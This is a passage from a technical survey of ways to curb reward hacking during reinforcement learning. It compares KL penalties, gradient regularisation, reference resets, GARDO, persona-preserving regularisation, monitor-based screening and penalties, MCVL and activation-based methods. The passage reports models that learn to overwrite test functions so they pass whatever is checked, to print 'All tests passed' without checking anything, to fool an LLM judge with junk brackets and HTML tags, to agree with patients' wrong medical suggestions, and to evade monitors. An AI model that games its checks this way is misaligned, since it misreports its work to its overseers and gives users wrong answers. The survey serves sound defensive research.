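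Breadth alone also cannot explain the results of Egashira and colleagues, since both of their trigger words worked on every prompt. The two hacks differed in what the model learned along with the word. It learned to open mostly correct reasoning with "Certainly", whereas with "Python" it learned to write code-like text and make up the program's output instead of doing the step-by-step arithmetic it needed for a correct answer. In the terms of the growth analysis, the score vector of the "Python" hack probably pointed against that of correct answers, in which case reward rises while correctness falls.

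## Penalties on how far and how sharply the policy moves

Some training methods penalize the policy for moving far from where it started, or for entering regions where small parameter changes greatly affect the reward. They require no monitor and no knowledge of which accepted responses are hacks. The standard method is the KL penalty.

### What the KL penalty does to the gradient

With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The gradient becomes

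$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)\,s\Big].$$

The penalty changes only the weight on each score vector. It lowers the weight of a response that is more likely than under the reference model and raises the weight of one that is less likely. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the penalty has no effect.

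Suppose $\beta = 0.05$ and a hack's probability has risen from 0.1% to 10%. The log-ratio is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, so the penalty takes 0.23 off the hack's reward of 1. A correct solution whose probability has risen by the same amount also loses 0.23, while one that has gone from 20% to 60% loses only 0.05. The penalty is therefore largest for outputs the reference model rarely wrote, including new ways of solving the problem.

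Penalizing the policy's distance from a fixed reference slows learning. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the right number of objects. Over 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 28% to 77% without a penalty, but only to 56% with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.01$ and to 41% with $\beta = 0.04$. The problem gets worse as training goes on, because the policy moves further from the reference as it improves, and the penalty can eventually outweigh the reward.

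*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups the KL penalty with early stopping as defences that cap the available gain, since neither distinguishes earned reward from hacked reward. A cap can still help. In earlier experiments that the paper describes, true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, so stopping near the peak was better than continuing. The optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps the reference model's odds between accepted responses, so the penalty should protect best when the reference model almost never hacks.

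Many recent recipes omit the penalty, partly because it slows learning. The developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped it, while Kimi K2's developers kept it, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026).

### The chi-squared alternative

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a different penalty by asking what would guarantee an improvement in true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the responses of a base policy, which plays the role of the reference model. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be a new policy's gains over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then, as long as the new policy produces nothing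 that the base policy could never produce,

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - 1\Big].$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If the policy has to move further for the same proxy gain, raising the divergence to 4, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss.

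The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base policy, while KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. A response that has become 1,000 times more likely counts as about 1,000 in the first average and 6.9 in the second. A chi-squared penalty can therefore rule out very unusual text while leaving more room for moderate changes.

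In practice, the difference between the KL and chi-squared penalties was small. Laidlaw and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, and used a larger reward model as the true reward. True reward was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The gap between the penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs. Neither penalty does much to suppress a hack that the base policy already produces often, because the hack's probability ratio can't grow very large.

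### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues let the policy move as far as it likes and penalise steepness instead. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

$$J(\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2$ is the squared length of the policy gradient and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The gradient of this objective is $g - \gamma Hg$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. That matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But the method needs only the product $Hg$, which measures how the gradient changes as the parameters move along $g$, and two ordinary gradients are enough to estimate it:

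1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current parameters $\theta$.
2. Move to $\theta - \varepsilon g$, a tiny step in the direction that lowers the reward, and compute the gradient $g'$ there from the same responses.
3. Return to $\theta$ and update along $g + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(g' - g)$, since $(g - g')/\varepsilon$ is approximately $Hg$.

The maths experiments set both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ to 0.001. With those values $g$ cancels out, and the update is $g'$, the gradient measured slightly downhill. This is close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older technique that also takes its gradient at a displaced point.

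With a single parameter, the update is $g(1 - \gamma H)$. At the foot of a narrow peak, the slope gets steeper on the way up, so $H$ is positive and the penalty shortens the step. If $\gamma H$ exceeds 1, the step reverses. Near the top, the slope levels off, so $H$ is negative and the penalty lengthens the step. At the top, the gradient is zero and so is the penalty, however narrow the peak. The method therefore makes narrow peaks hard to climb, but it doesn't push the policy off one it has already climbed. With many parameters, $H$ stretches some directions more than others, so the penalty changes the gradient's direction as well as its length, and Adam's rescaling doesn't simply cancel the penalty.

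The extra gradient adds little to training time because most of that time is spent generating responses. In one maths experiment, generating a batch took 7.4 seconds on average, and the penalty lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds.

### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues argue that steepness is related to reward hacking, reasoning from the parameters to the outputs and from the outputs to the reward.

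In supervised learning, penalising the gradient's length is known to steer training towards flat optima. In reinforcement learning, an optimum is flat if no small change to the parameters reduces expected reward by much.

Suppose the policy draws its output, a point in a continuous space, from a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on the parameters. A small change to the parameters shifts the mean. If every such shift leaves the expected proxy reward almost unchanged, and the proxy reward has no sudden kinks, then the proxy reward must be nearly flat around the mean. Two nearby outputs will then rarely receive very different proxy rewards.

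The last step assumes that the true reward is smooth, changing by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Two outputs a distance $\delta$ apart can then differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If the proxy rewards differ by more than $K$, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, the proxy has exaggerated the difference. Ackermann and colleagues measure such errors with the Bradley–Terry loss. It scores how well a reward predicts which of two responses a judge prefers, on the assumption that the probability of preferring one is $\sigma(\text{difference in reward})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They prove that

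$$\text{excess loss} \ge 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P,$$

where $P$ is the probability that two sampled outputs form such a pair. If $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and 10% of pairs are of this kind, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

Under this inequality, steep regions imply errors in the proxy reward, so avoiding them removes one source of error, but the proxy can also be wrong where it is flat.

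The assumptions fit language models poorly, because the models output sequences of discrete tokens with no obvious distance between them, and changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps using the model's own activations. They accept that in reasoning tasks arguably only one answer deserves any reward, which would break the smoothness assumption. The argument gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

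### Reference resets

Some of the evidence comes from a different technique, reference resets, which keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. This lets the policy move far from the original reference model in stages.

Ackermann and colleagues interpret resets as an indirect form of gradient regularisation, because stochastic gradient descent on its own tends slightly to settle in flat regions if training continues for long enough. In their runs, the gradient norm jumped after each reset, while the reward rose quickly, and fell once the reward levelled off. The sharpness of the optimum and the Bradley–Terry loss fell with it, so each new stage began with a reward model that was more accurate on the policy's current outputs.

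They tested resets on summarising Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained a smaller reward model on its labels to supply the proxy reward. The table shows how often the larger model scored the trained policy's summary above a reference summary.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
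| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

If every stage reached its optimum, $k$ stages at strength $\beta$ would end at the same policy as a single stage at strength $\beta/k$, so resets would only weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets do more than this by comparing resets at $\beta = 0.3$ with a fixed reference at $\beta = 0.06$. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward. Lowering $\beta$ gradually during training closed only part of the gap.

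So the path the policy takes matters, as well as where it ends up. Flatness could explain this, but so could another difference, which Ackermann and colleagues mention. Resets keep each stage close to a region found to be good in the previous stage, and a weaker penalty towards the original model does not.

### Does penalising the gradient directly work?

The researchers tested direct gradient regularisation without a KL penalty. They first trained Qwen2.5 models to follow general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results. The 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference responses 44.2% of the time without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. At 1.5 billion parameters, they repeated the whole pipeline three times. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty every time, by 1.6 to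 3.2 points, but resets did better than gradient regularisation in the run with the most accurate reward model. The researchers stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, so these results provide little evidence about whether hacking would have appeared later.

The maths experiments used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with two kinds of reward. The first used fixed rules to give up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for formatting. The second replaced the check on correctness with a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that received the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

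| Training | Rules, 0.5B model | Rules, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The judge columns contain the clearest reward hacking. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to write large numbers of brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to misgrade its answers. Its judged score rose sharply while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The gradient norm increased as the hacking began. The larger model ended up far worse than before training. Gradient regularisation prevented this collapse and gave higher accuracy than the KL penalty.

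The gains were smaller when fixed rules set the reward. Unpenalised training concentrated on the easy formatting points, while gradient regularisation earned slightly fewer of them but improved accuracy. On MATH, a harder problem set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% accuracy with gradient regularisation and 54.8% without a penalty. Most of the difference was on harder problems, where accuracy fell after the first 250 steps of unpenalised training. Ackermann and colleagues count this neglect of hard problems as reward hacking, but a correct answer to an easy problem isn't a hack in the sense used here.

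The comparison with the KL penalty is less reliable in the maths experiments than in the instruction-following ones. The researchers reused conservative penalty strengths for both methods without tuning them for maths. A weaker KL penalty might have done better on fixed rules, where using no penalty beat the KL penalty they chose. Gradient regularisation also may not always beat a KL penalty. In single-run tests of design choices on the summarisation task, it scored at most 58.4% with Pythia 1B, below the 62.2% that a tuned KL penalty scored in the main comparison, though the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

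### Hacks in flat regions

Hacks are not necessarily sharp optima. The brackets that fooled the judge probably were, since a slightly different string might not have worked. But in Countdown-Code, once the model has replaced the test with one that accepts everything, it can change almost anything else in its response and still earn full reward, whereas an honest solution fails if one number is wrong. The hack could easily be the flatter optimum on such a task.

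Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could itself cause hacking on a reward with flat, incorrect optima, and that a small gradient norm would then be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this happening.

Gradient regularisation worked less well in two later papers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports that hacks became more likely under it in a bandit with a neural policy. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that it left true reward less stable than projecting updates onto trusted directions did.

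*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also proves a limit on every penalty of this type. Two worlds could have the same verifier and the same policy, but the accepted responses that are correct in one could be hacks in the other. A penalty calculated only from the policy and the verifier's rewards gives the same update in both worlds, so an update that makes hacks less likely in one makes correct answers less likely in the other. Such a penalty can therefore reduce hacking without reducing correctness only under a further assumption, such as that hacks are sharp or that the reference model rarely produces them.

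### Penalising only suspicious samples

GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, uses outside information to decide where to apply the KL penalty, and penalizes only images whose proxy reward looks untrustworthy. They work on image generation, where reward models are especially prone to hacking, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026).

GARDO ranks every image in a batch by the proxy reward and by two auxiliary reward models that are not part of the reward. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch that it beats on the proxy reward, minus the average share that it beats on the auxiliary models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy reward but only 30% and 40% on the auxiliary models has an uncertainty of $0.95 - 0.35 = 0.60$, which suggests that the policy is exploiting the proxy. If it instead beat 90% and 80% on the auxiliary models,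 its uncertainty would be 0.10 and it would probably not be penalised. He et al. found that penalising about the most uncertain 10% of images was enough.

GARDO also resets the reference model when the policy has moved a set distance from it or after a maximum number of steps. It increases the advantage of successful images that look different from the rest of their group.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two proxy rewards. One measures how accurately an image reproduces the requested text, and the other, GenEval, checks the number, colour and position of the objects in the image. The table also gives scores on HPSv3, a model of human preferences that GARDO used neither as a reward nor to measure uncertainty.

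| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training | GenEval | HPSv3 after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO kept almost all of the proxy reward that the ordinary penalty lost. With $\beta = 0.04$, it reached 77% accuracy on the counting task, the same as unpenalised training, while the ordinary penalty reached 41% at the same strength. Quality recovered less fully. After GenEval training, the HPSv3 score was still below the untrained model's, and part of the recovery came from GARDO's diversity component rather than its selective penalty.

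He and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its dependence on auxiliary reward models. Those models also have to give low scores to images that exploit the proxy's errors, since an image that all three models overrate gets a low uncertainty and no penalty. Using the idea in coding would require a second way to evaluate the program that can catch faults the test suite misses.

### Penalising change under the default prompt

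Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, choose the context in which to apply a KL penalty, rather than the samples. They propose that a language model has a default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under other system prompts (the instructions placed before a user's request). Their persona-preserving regularisation (PPR) trains the model under one system prompt and penalises changes in how it responds without one:

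$$J(\theta; s_{\text{train}}) - w\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{\text{default}}, x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_{\text{default}}, x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $s_{\text{train}}$ and $s_{\text{default}}$ are the two contexts and $w$ is the penalty's strength. The penalty affects what the model writes under the training prompt only through the parameters that the two contexts share.

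Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The grader called a test function that the model could define, so an empty function earned as much as a correct solution. They counted a response as a hack if it defined such a function and its solution was wrong, and they measured accuracy with the real tests. The results below are for the training prompt, with both penalties at a strength of 0.05.

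| Training | Accuracy | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with PPR | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Without a penalty, the model also hacked on 53.6% of responses when its prompt forbade hacking. PPR and the ordinary KL penalty both reduced this to zero, which is expected for the KL penalty because the starting model never hacked. PPR kept 6.2 of the 7.4 points of accuracy that reinforcement learning had added, while the KL penalty kept only 2.7. However, accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the evidence that PPR prevents hacking is much stronger than the evidence that it preserves more ability than a KL penalty. A weaker KL penalty might also have kept more of the gain.

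It is surprising that PPR prevents hacking under the training prompt. When Zhao and colleagues used the same idea in supervised fine-tuning, where the training examples demonstrate hacks directly, Qwen3-4B's rate of hacking fell from 69.5% to 10.7% under other prompts but rose from 69.0% to 74.2% under the training prompt. They suggest that reinforcement learning differs because the model has to find a hack by chance before training can reinforce it, and the penalty makes that less likely in every context.

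If that is right, PPR depends on the model rarely hacking to begin with. If a model already hacked often under the training prompt, reinforcement learning would have plenty of hacks to reinforce, and PPR might then confine the hacking to that prompt, as it did in supervised fine-tuning. Tests under only the default prompt would miss the hacking.

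## Leaving flagged responses out of the update

If a monitor can pick out individual hacks, training can screen them out of the update or penalise them by lowering their reward, instead of restraining the whole policy. Wong, Engels and Nanda studied ways of using a monitor during training in a December 2025 benchmark, a workshop paper (*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*) and a larger November 2026 follow-up (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*).

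### How removal changes the other weights

GRPO measures each response against its group, so removing one response changes the weights on the others. Wong and colleagues leave flagged responses out of the group's mean and standard deviation. In a group with one correct answer, one flagged hack and two failures, the correct answer gets a weight of +1.41 and each failure gets −0.71. They still apply the KL penalty to flagged responses, to keep its total effect comparable with runs that don't use screening.

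*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to filter out reasoning that is only for show. It handles the baseline differently, counting a flagged response as a zero in the group's mean and standard deviation before leaving it out of the update. In the same group of four, the correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, as they would under a penalty that cut the hack's reward to zero, but the hack gets 0 instead of −0.58. The weights now add up to +0.58, so on balance the update raises the probability of the responses it includes.

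Removing responses also shrinks the batch. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to a hard problem, the monitor flags 12, and the other four all fail. Those four have equal rewards, so their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. If the monitor flags a large share of responses, this can happen to many groups.

### The LeetCode benchmark

For the December benchmark, Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. As in Zhao and colleagues' LeetCode task, a response can replace the real tests by defining its own test function. A response counts as a hack if it passes its own tests but fails the real ones. Passing whichever tests run earns 3 points, and correctly formatted code earns another 0.5.

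Each method had three training runs of 200 GRPO steps. Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in only 0.09% of its responses. Without a monitor, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end 79% of its responses to test problems were hacks. Another 14% solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. A model trained with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time. The researchers measured coding performance with the loophole closed, so hacks could not inflate the scores.

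The experiments used five monitors. A perfect monitor used the results of the real tests. Two simulated monitors randomly flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels, giving accuracies of 90% and 70%. The fourth was a probe trained on responses from models that had already learned to hack, and the fifth was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a prompt describing ways to exploit the tests. The penalty was 3 points, equal to the reward for passing.

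With the perfect monitor, the hacking rate stayed at about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both models ended up better at coding than the model trained with the loophole closed, which surprised the researchers, who could not explain it. When the monitor made random errors, penalties prevented more hacking than screening did, but they also reduced coding performance more.

Penalizing responses flagged by the probe also kept the hacking rate at 0%, while screening them out led to hacking in one of three runs. The language model was much less accurate as a monitor, at about 50% during training. It caught most hacks but also flagged many honest responses. Penalizing the responses it flagged still gave some protection, but screening them out led to hacking in two of three runs, and coding performance suffered with both methods.

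Across all the monitors, hacking ended above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. At equal monitor accuracy, screening preserved 2.3 percentage points more coding performance than the penalty, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 4.3. Most runs either avoided hacking or hacked heavily, so with three runs per method, one unlucky run could change a method's average a lot.

### When a penalty is too small

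The one penalty run that hacked heavily used the 90%-accurate monitor, and its failure is easy to explain with arithmetic. A hack that the monitor catches earns 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 points, the same as an ordinary wrong answer. A hack that it misses earns the full 3.5. The average hack therefore earns

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

so on a problem that the model can't solve, hacking pays better than an honest failure.

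Honest attempts earn more reward than hacks only if they succeed often enough. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of its honest attempts, an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3p - 0.3$ on average. This exceeds the hack's average of 0.8 when $p$ is above 0.2. The model's average success rate on the training problems was about 20% at the start, so hacking initially earned more reward on many of them. In the November experiments, the model was solving about 35% of problems by the time hacking usually began to rise sharply. At that rate, an honest attempt earns 1.25 on average.

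Raising the penalty to 4 points would bring the average hack down to −0.1. It would also raise the cost of each false alarm.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a group contains two correct solutions and two wrong ones, and the monitor mistakenly flags one of the correct solutions. Under the 3-point penalty, the rewards are 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The unflagged correct solution gets a weight of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so the update discourages the flagged correct solution as strongly as the wrong ones. Under screening, the flagged solution gets no weight, the other correct solution gets +1.41, and the wrong ones get −0.71 each. The update loses one useful example but doesn't train the model away from a correct answer.

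Wong and colleagues attribute the greater loss of coding performance under penalties to GRPO's use of a single weight for a whole response. A penalty therefore falls on every line of the program, including lines that had nothing to do with the flag. With a perfect monitor, the model can learn over many examples that replacing the tests is what lowers the reward. With a monitor that is 70% accurate, the penalties probably also discourage ordinary code to some extent.

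False alarms can also keep screening from preventing hacks. In one run that used the probe for screening, the probe became less accurate and began to flag more than half of all responses. Correct solutions were rare, so the few hacks it missed had a large influence on the remaining batch, and hacks soon dominated the update.

Gating can be partial. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) discounts advantages by degrees. Ward and colleagues use filtering and penalties as baselines for gradient routing.

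### How hacking survives perfect screening

The hacking rate under perfect screening was only 0.9%, but hacks slowly became more common in those runs even though none ever entered the update. When Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment in November with ten runs of 400 steps each, hacking broke out in four.

The cause is the definition of a hack. A response that replaces the tests but also solves the problem doesn't count as one, because it would have passed the real tests. The monitor therefore doesn't flag it, and it earns full reward. The update then reinforces the whole response, including the replacement tests. When the model replaces the tests on a problem it can't solve, the response is a hack. The monitor removes that response from the update, but nothing makes the hack less likely next time.

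In one of these runs, most of the responses that remained after screening replaced the tests. Some of these were correct solutions, and others were failed hacks that didn't pass their own tests. This is an example of the leakage described in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. In this case, the behavior that correct answers and hacks share is replacing the tests.

A penalty offers more protection than leaving flagged responses out because, when a group contains an honest solution and a penalised hack, the update lowers the probability of the hack and, with it, the probability of replacing the tests. The December penalty runs with a perfect monitor showed few or no increases in hacking. However, the penalty works only when rewards differ within a group. If a group contains only flagged hacks and ordinary wrong answers, every reward is 0.5 and the penalty has no effect.

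Screening could avoid the problem by removing every response that replaces the tests, whether or not it solves the task. That requires knowing which habit leads to hacking, which is easy in this environment but may not be in others. In later experiments, Wong and colleagues approximate this broader screening by using a monitor sensitive enough to catch many failed attempts as well as successful hacks.

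Another option is to filter out hacks before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the arithmetic game Countdown, after supervised fine-tuning on examples that can include hacks. Removing the hacks from those examples kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78. When the hacks stayed in, penalties during reinforcement learning still reduced hacking to below 20% and let the true reward keep improving. Larger penalties worked better. Clean examples do not guarantee that a model won't learn to hack, however. Qwen3-4B learned the LeetCode hack from a starting rate of 0.09%.

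Penalties with realistic monitors also did worse in the November experiments. In most of those runs the model still learned to hack, because training favoured hacks that the monitor missed. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but created more pressure to evade the monitor. The December probe probably succeeded in large part because it had been trained on examples of this exact hack.

### Sycophancy in medical advice

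The workshop paper added an environment in which the hack is a matter of degree. The model answers patients' questions, each of which ends with a suggestion from the patient that is right half the time. In one example, the patient asks how everyday habits affect teeth and then suggests that smoking strengthens the gums. An answer consistent with a real physician's earns 1 point, a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5, and any other wrong answer earns 0.

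The hack is agreeing with a wrong suggestion. The model learned to do this more often even though it never earns as much as a correct answer, possibly because agreeing is the next best way to earn reward on questions the model rarely gets right. Unlike in the LeetCode task, the model already hacked some of the time before training, so the researchers measured how much the rate changed instead of counting the runs in which the model hacked.

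The workshop paper reports that its best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. In the November paper's experiments in this environment, a penalty based on a sycophancy probe did not reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues then replaced the penalty with screening, lowered the probe's threshold for flagging a response, and swapped the hardest questions for easier ones. Together these changes cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Medical accuracy on questions without any suggestion from the patient fell by 1.2 points.

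Accuracy fell surprisingly little given how poor the probe was. On held-out responses, lowering the threshold raised the share of hacks the probe caught from 18% to 75%, but the probe then also flagged 48% of the honest responses. Screening can apparently discard a large share of honest responses and still leave enough to learn from, at least on this task. The easier questions may have helped by supplying more correct answers. In the LeetCode environment, easier problems alone reduced the share of unmonitored runs that hacked from 100% to 60%.

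Penalties could work here too. A language model judge with a lower threshold and easier questions cut hacking by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy. A third environment rewarded detailed biographies, which led the model to invent facts. There, screening with a probe did slightly worse than a penalty, and even the improved probe method reduced hacking by only 9 points. These results don't support preferring screening in general. Wong and colleagues recommend it for probes, where it prevented the model from shifting its activations to evade the monitor, but they found no such advantage with language model judges.

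### Judging an experience by what it would teach

The monitors in these experiments classify a response by its contents, which is how correct solutions with replaced tests get past them. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) instead test what an agent would learn from an experience before letting it train on that experience.

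Their method, MCVL, applies the idea of gating outside policy gradients. It works with value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the total future reward of each possible action and uses those estimates to choose what to do. The agent learns from a store of transitions. Each transition records a situation, the agent's action, the reward and the next situation. MCVL decides whether a new transition may enter the store:

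1. Compare the observed reward with the prediction of a learned reward model. If they nearly agree, admit the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent and train them for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
3. Run both copies from the same starting situations and score their behaviour with a frozen copy of the agent's current estimates. The score is the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts over a fixed number of steps, plus the estimated value of whatever follows, with later rewards counting for less.
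4. Admit the transition if the copy that trained on it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise, discard the transition and restart the episode.

In one test environment, the agent should push a box up, but pressing a cell at the bottom gives 5 spurious points. A copy that trains on this transition learns to press the cell repeatedly, which moves the box down. The frozen reward model was trained on a version of the game without the bonus, so it predicts no extra points for pressing the cell. This copy scores lower than the copy that kept pushing the box up, so MCVL discards the transition.

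MCVL guarantees that if each score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true expected return, admitting a transition can lower the forecast policy's true return by at most $2\varepsilon$. For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and training on a transition would lower the true return from 10 to 7. The copy trained on it scores at most 8 and the other copy scores at least 9, so MCVL rejects the transition. However, nothing ensures that $\varepsilon$ is small.

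Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four small grid games and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Ordinary agents learned to hack, while MCVL agents ended up performing about as well on the true reward as an agent trained directly on it. They also examined penalties on distance from a safe policy, including KL and chi-squared divergence penalties. For each grid game, they checked whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the true reward above both the safe policy and the hacking one. In all runs of one game and most runs of two others, no strength did.

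Much of MCVL's success may come from its reward model. Opryshko and colleagues also trained agents without the gate, using the predictions of a reward model frozen after the initial training. This simpler method matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in one grid game where MCVL succeeded. It also failed in another, but that comparison wasn't fair because MCVL used a special model of the environment there. The clearest evidence for the gate therefore comes from a single game.

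Discarding suspicious transitions worked better than keeping them with a large negative reward, but for a reason specific to this method. Penalised transitions stay in the store and discourage hacking in both copies, so the forecasts no longer show the effect of training on a new suspicious transition. The result therefore gives little reason to prefer discarding over penalising under GRPO.

The forecasts also have to cover many updates. Comparing the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, since one update barely changes behaviour. In the grid games, each copy trained for 5,000 steps per check. On the robot tasks, where most transitions passed without a check, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. Applying the same procedure to a language model would mean training two copies of it for each suspicious response, unless there were a way to forecast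 with less compute.

MCVL also needs initial data without hacks. Without any, it hacked just as the ordinary agent did. In the box game, 300 steps of initial training were enough in every run. For the robots, data from random movements sufficed because those movements rarely triggered the faulty rewards. MCVL can't help if the initial data already rewards the wrong behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game that awards points for collecting boosts. A reward model trained on those points would score circling to collect more boosts highly, so MCVL would admit the transitions that teach the agent to circle.

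## Scaling updates by signals from inside the model

The monitors in the LeetCode experiments needed either examples of the hack to train on or a second language model to judge each response. Other methods compute a score from a model's own activations or gradients and use it to decide how much each response contributes to the update. Wu and Tang call their version Advantage Modification, which they developed after noticing an odd pattern in how models learn to hack.

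### The rebound

Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a task much like Wong and colleagues' benchmark. It used medium and hard LeetCode problems, a test function the model could rewrite, and a maximum reward of 3.5 points. The prompt never suggested rewriting the tests.

Hacking came in three phases. During the first ten steps or so, the models rewrote the tests in many responses but gained nothing, because they wrote plausible test cases that their own solutions then failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully, with a function that prints a message such as "All tests passed" and checks nothing. Both models went through all three phases with each of five random seeds.

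Wu and Tang attribute the rebound to too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never went back to hacking, while Llama solved fewer problems and did go back. They also capped how many correct responses, out of 256 responses per step, could contribute to the update. Lowering the cap from 50 to 10 brought the hacking back sooner. Like the false alarms in Wong and colleagues' failed probe run, the cap drops correct answers from the update and leaves the hacks in.

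### Extracting the shortcut direction

The method needs a hacking direction, and Wu and Tang obtain one without any examples of hacking in code:

1. Write 80 pairs of sentences that differ in one concept. In one pair, the first sentence proposes raising a support team's score by closing tickets without fixing anything, and the second proposes fixing the underlying problem.
2. Run 60 of the pairs through the model and record the activations at the last token of each sentence, in the layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network.
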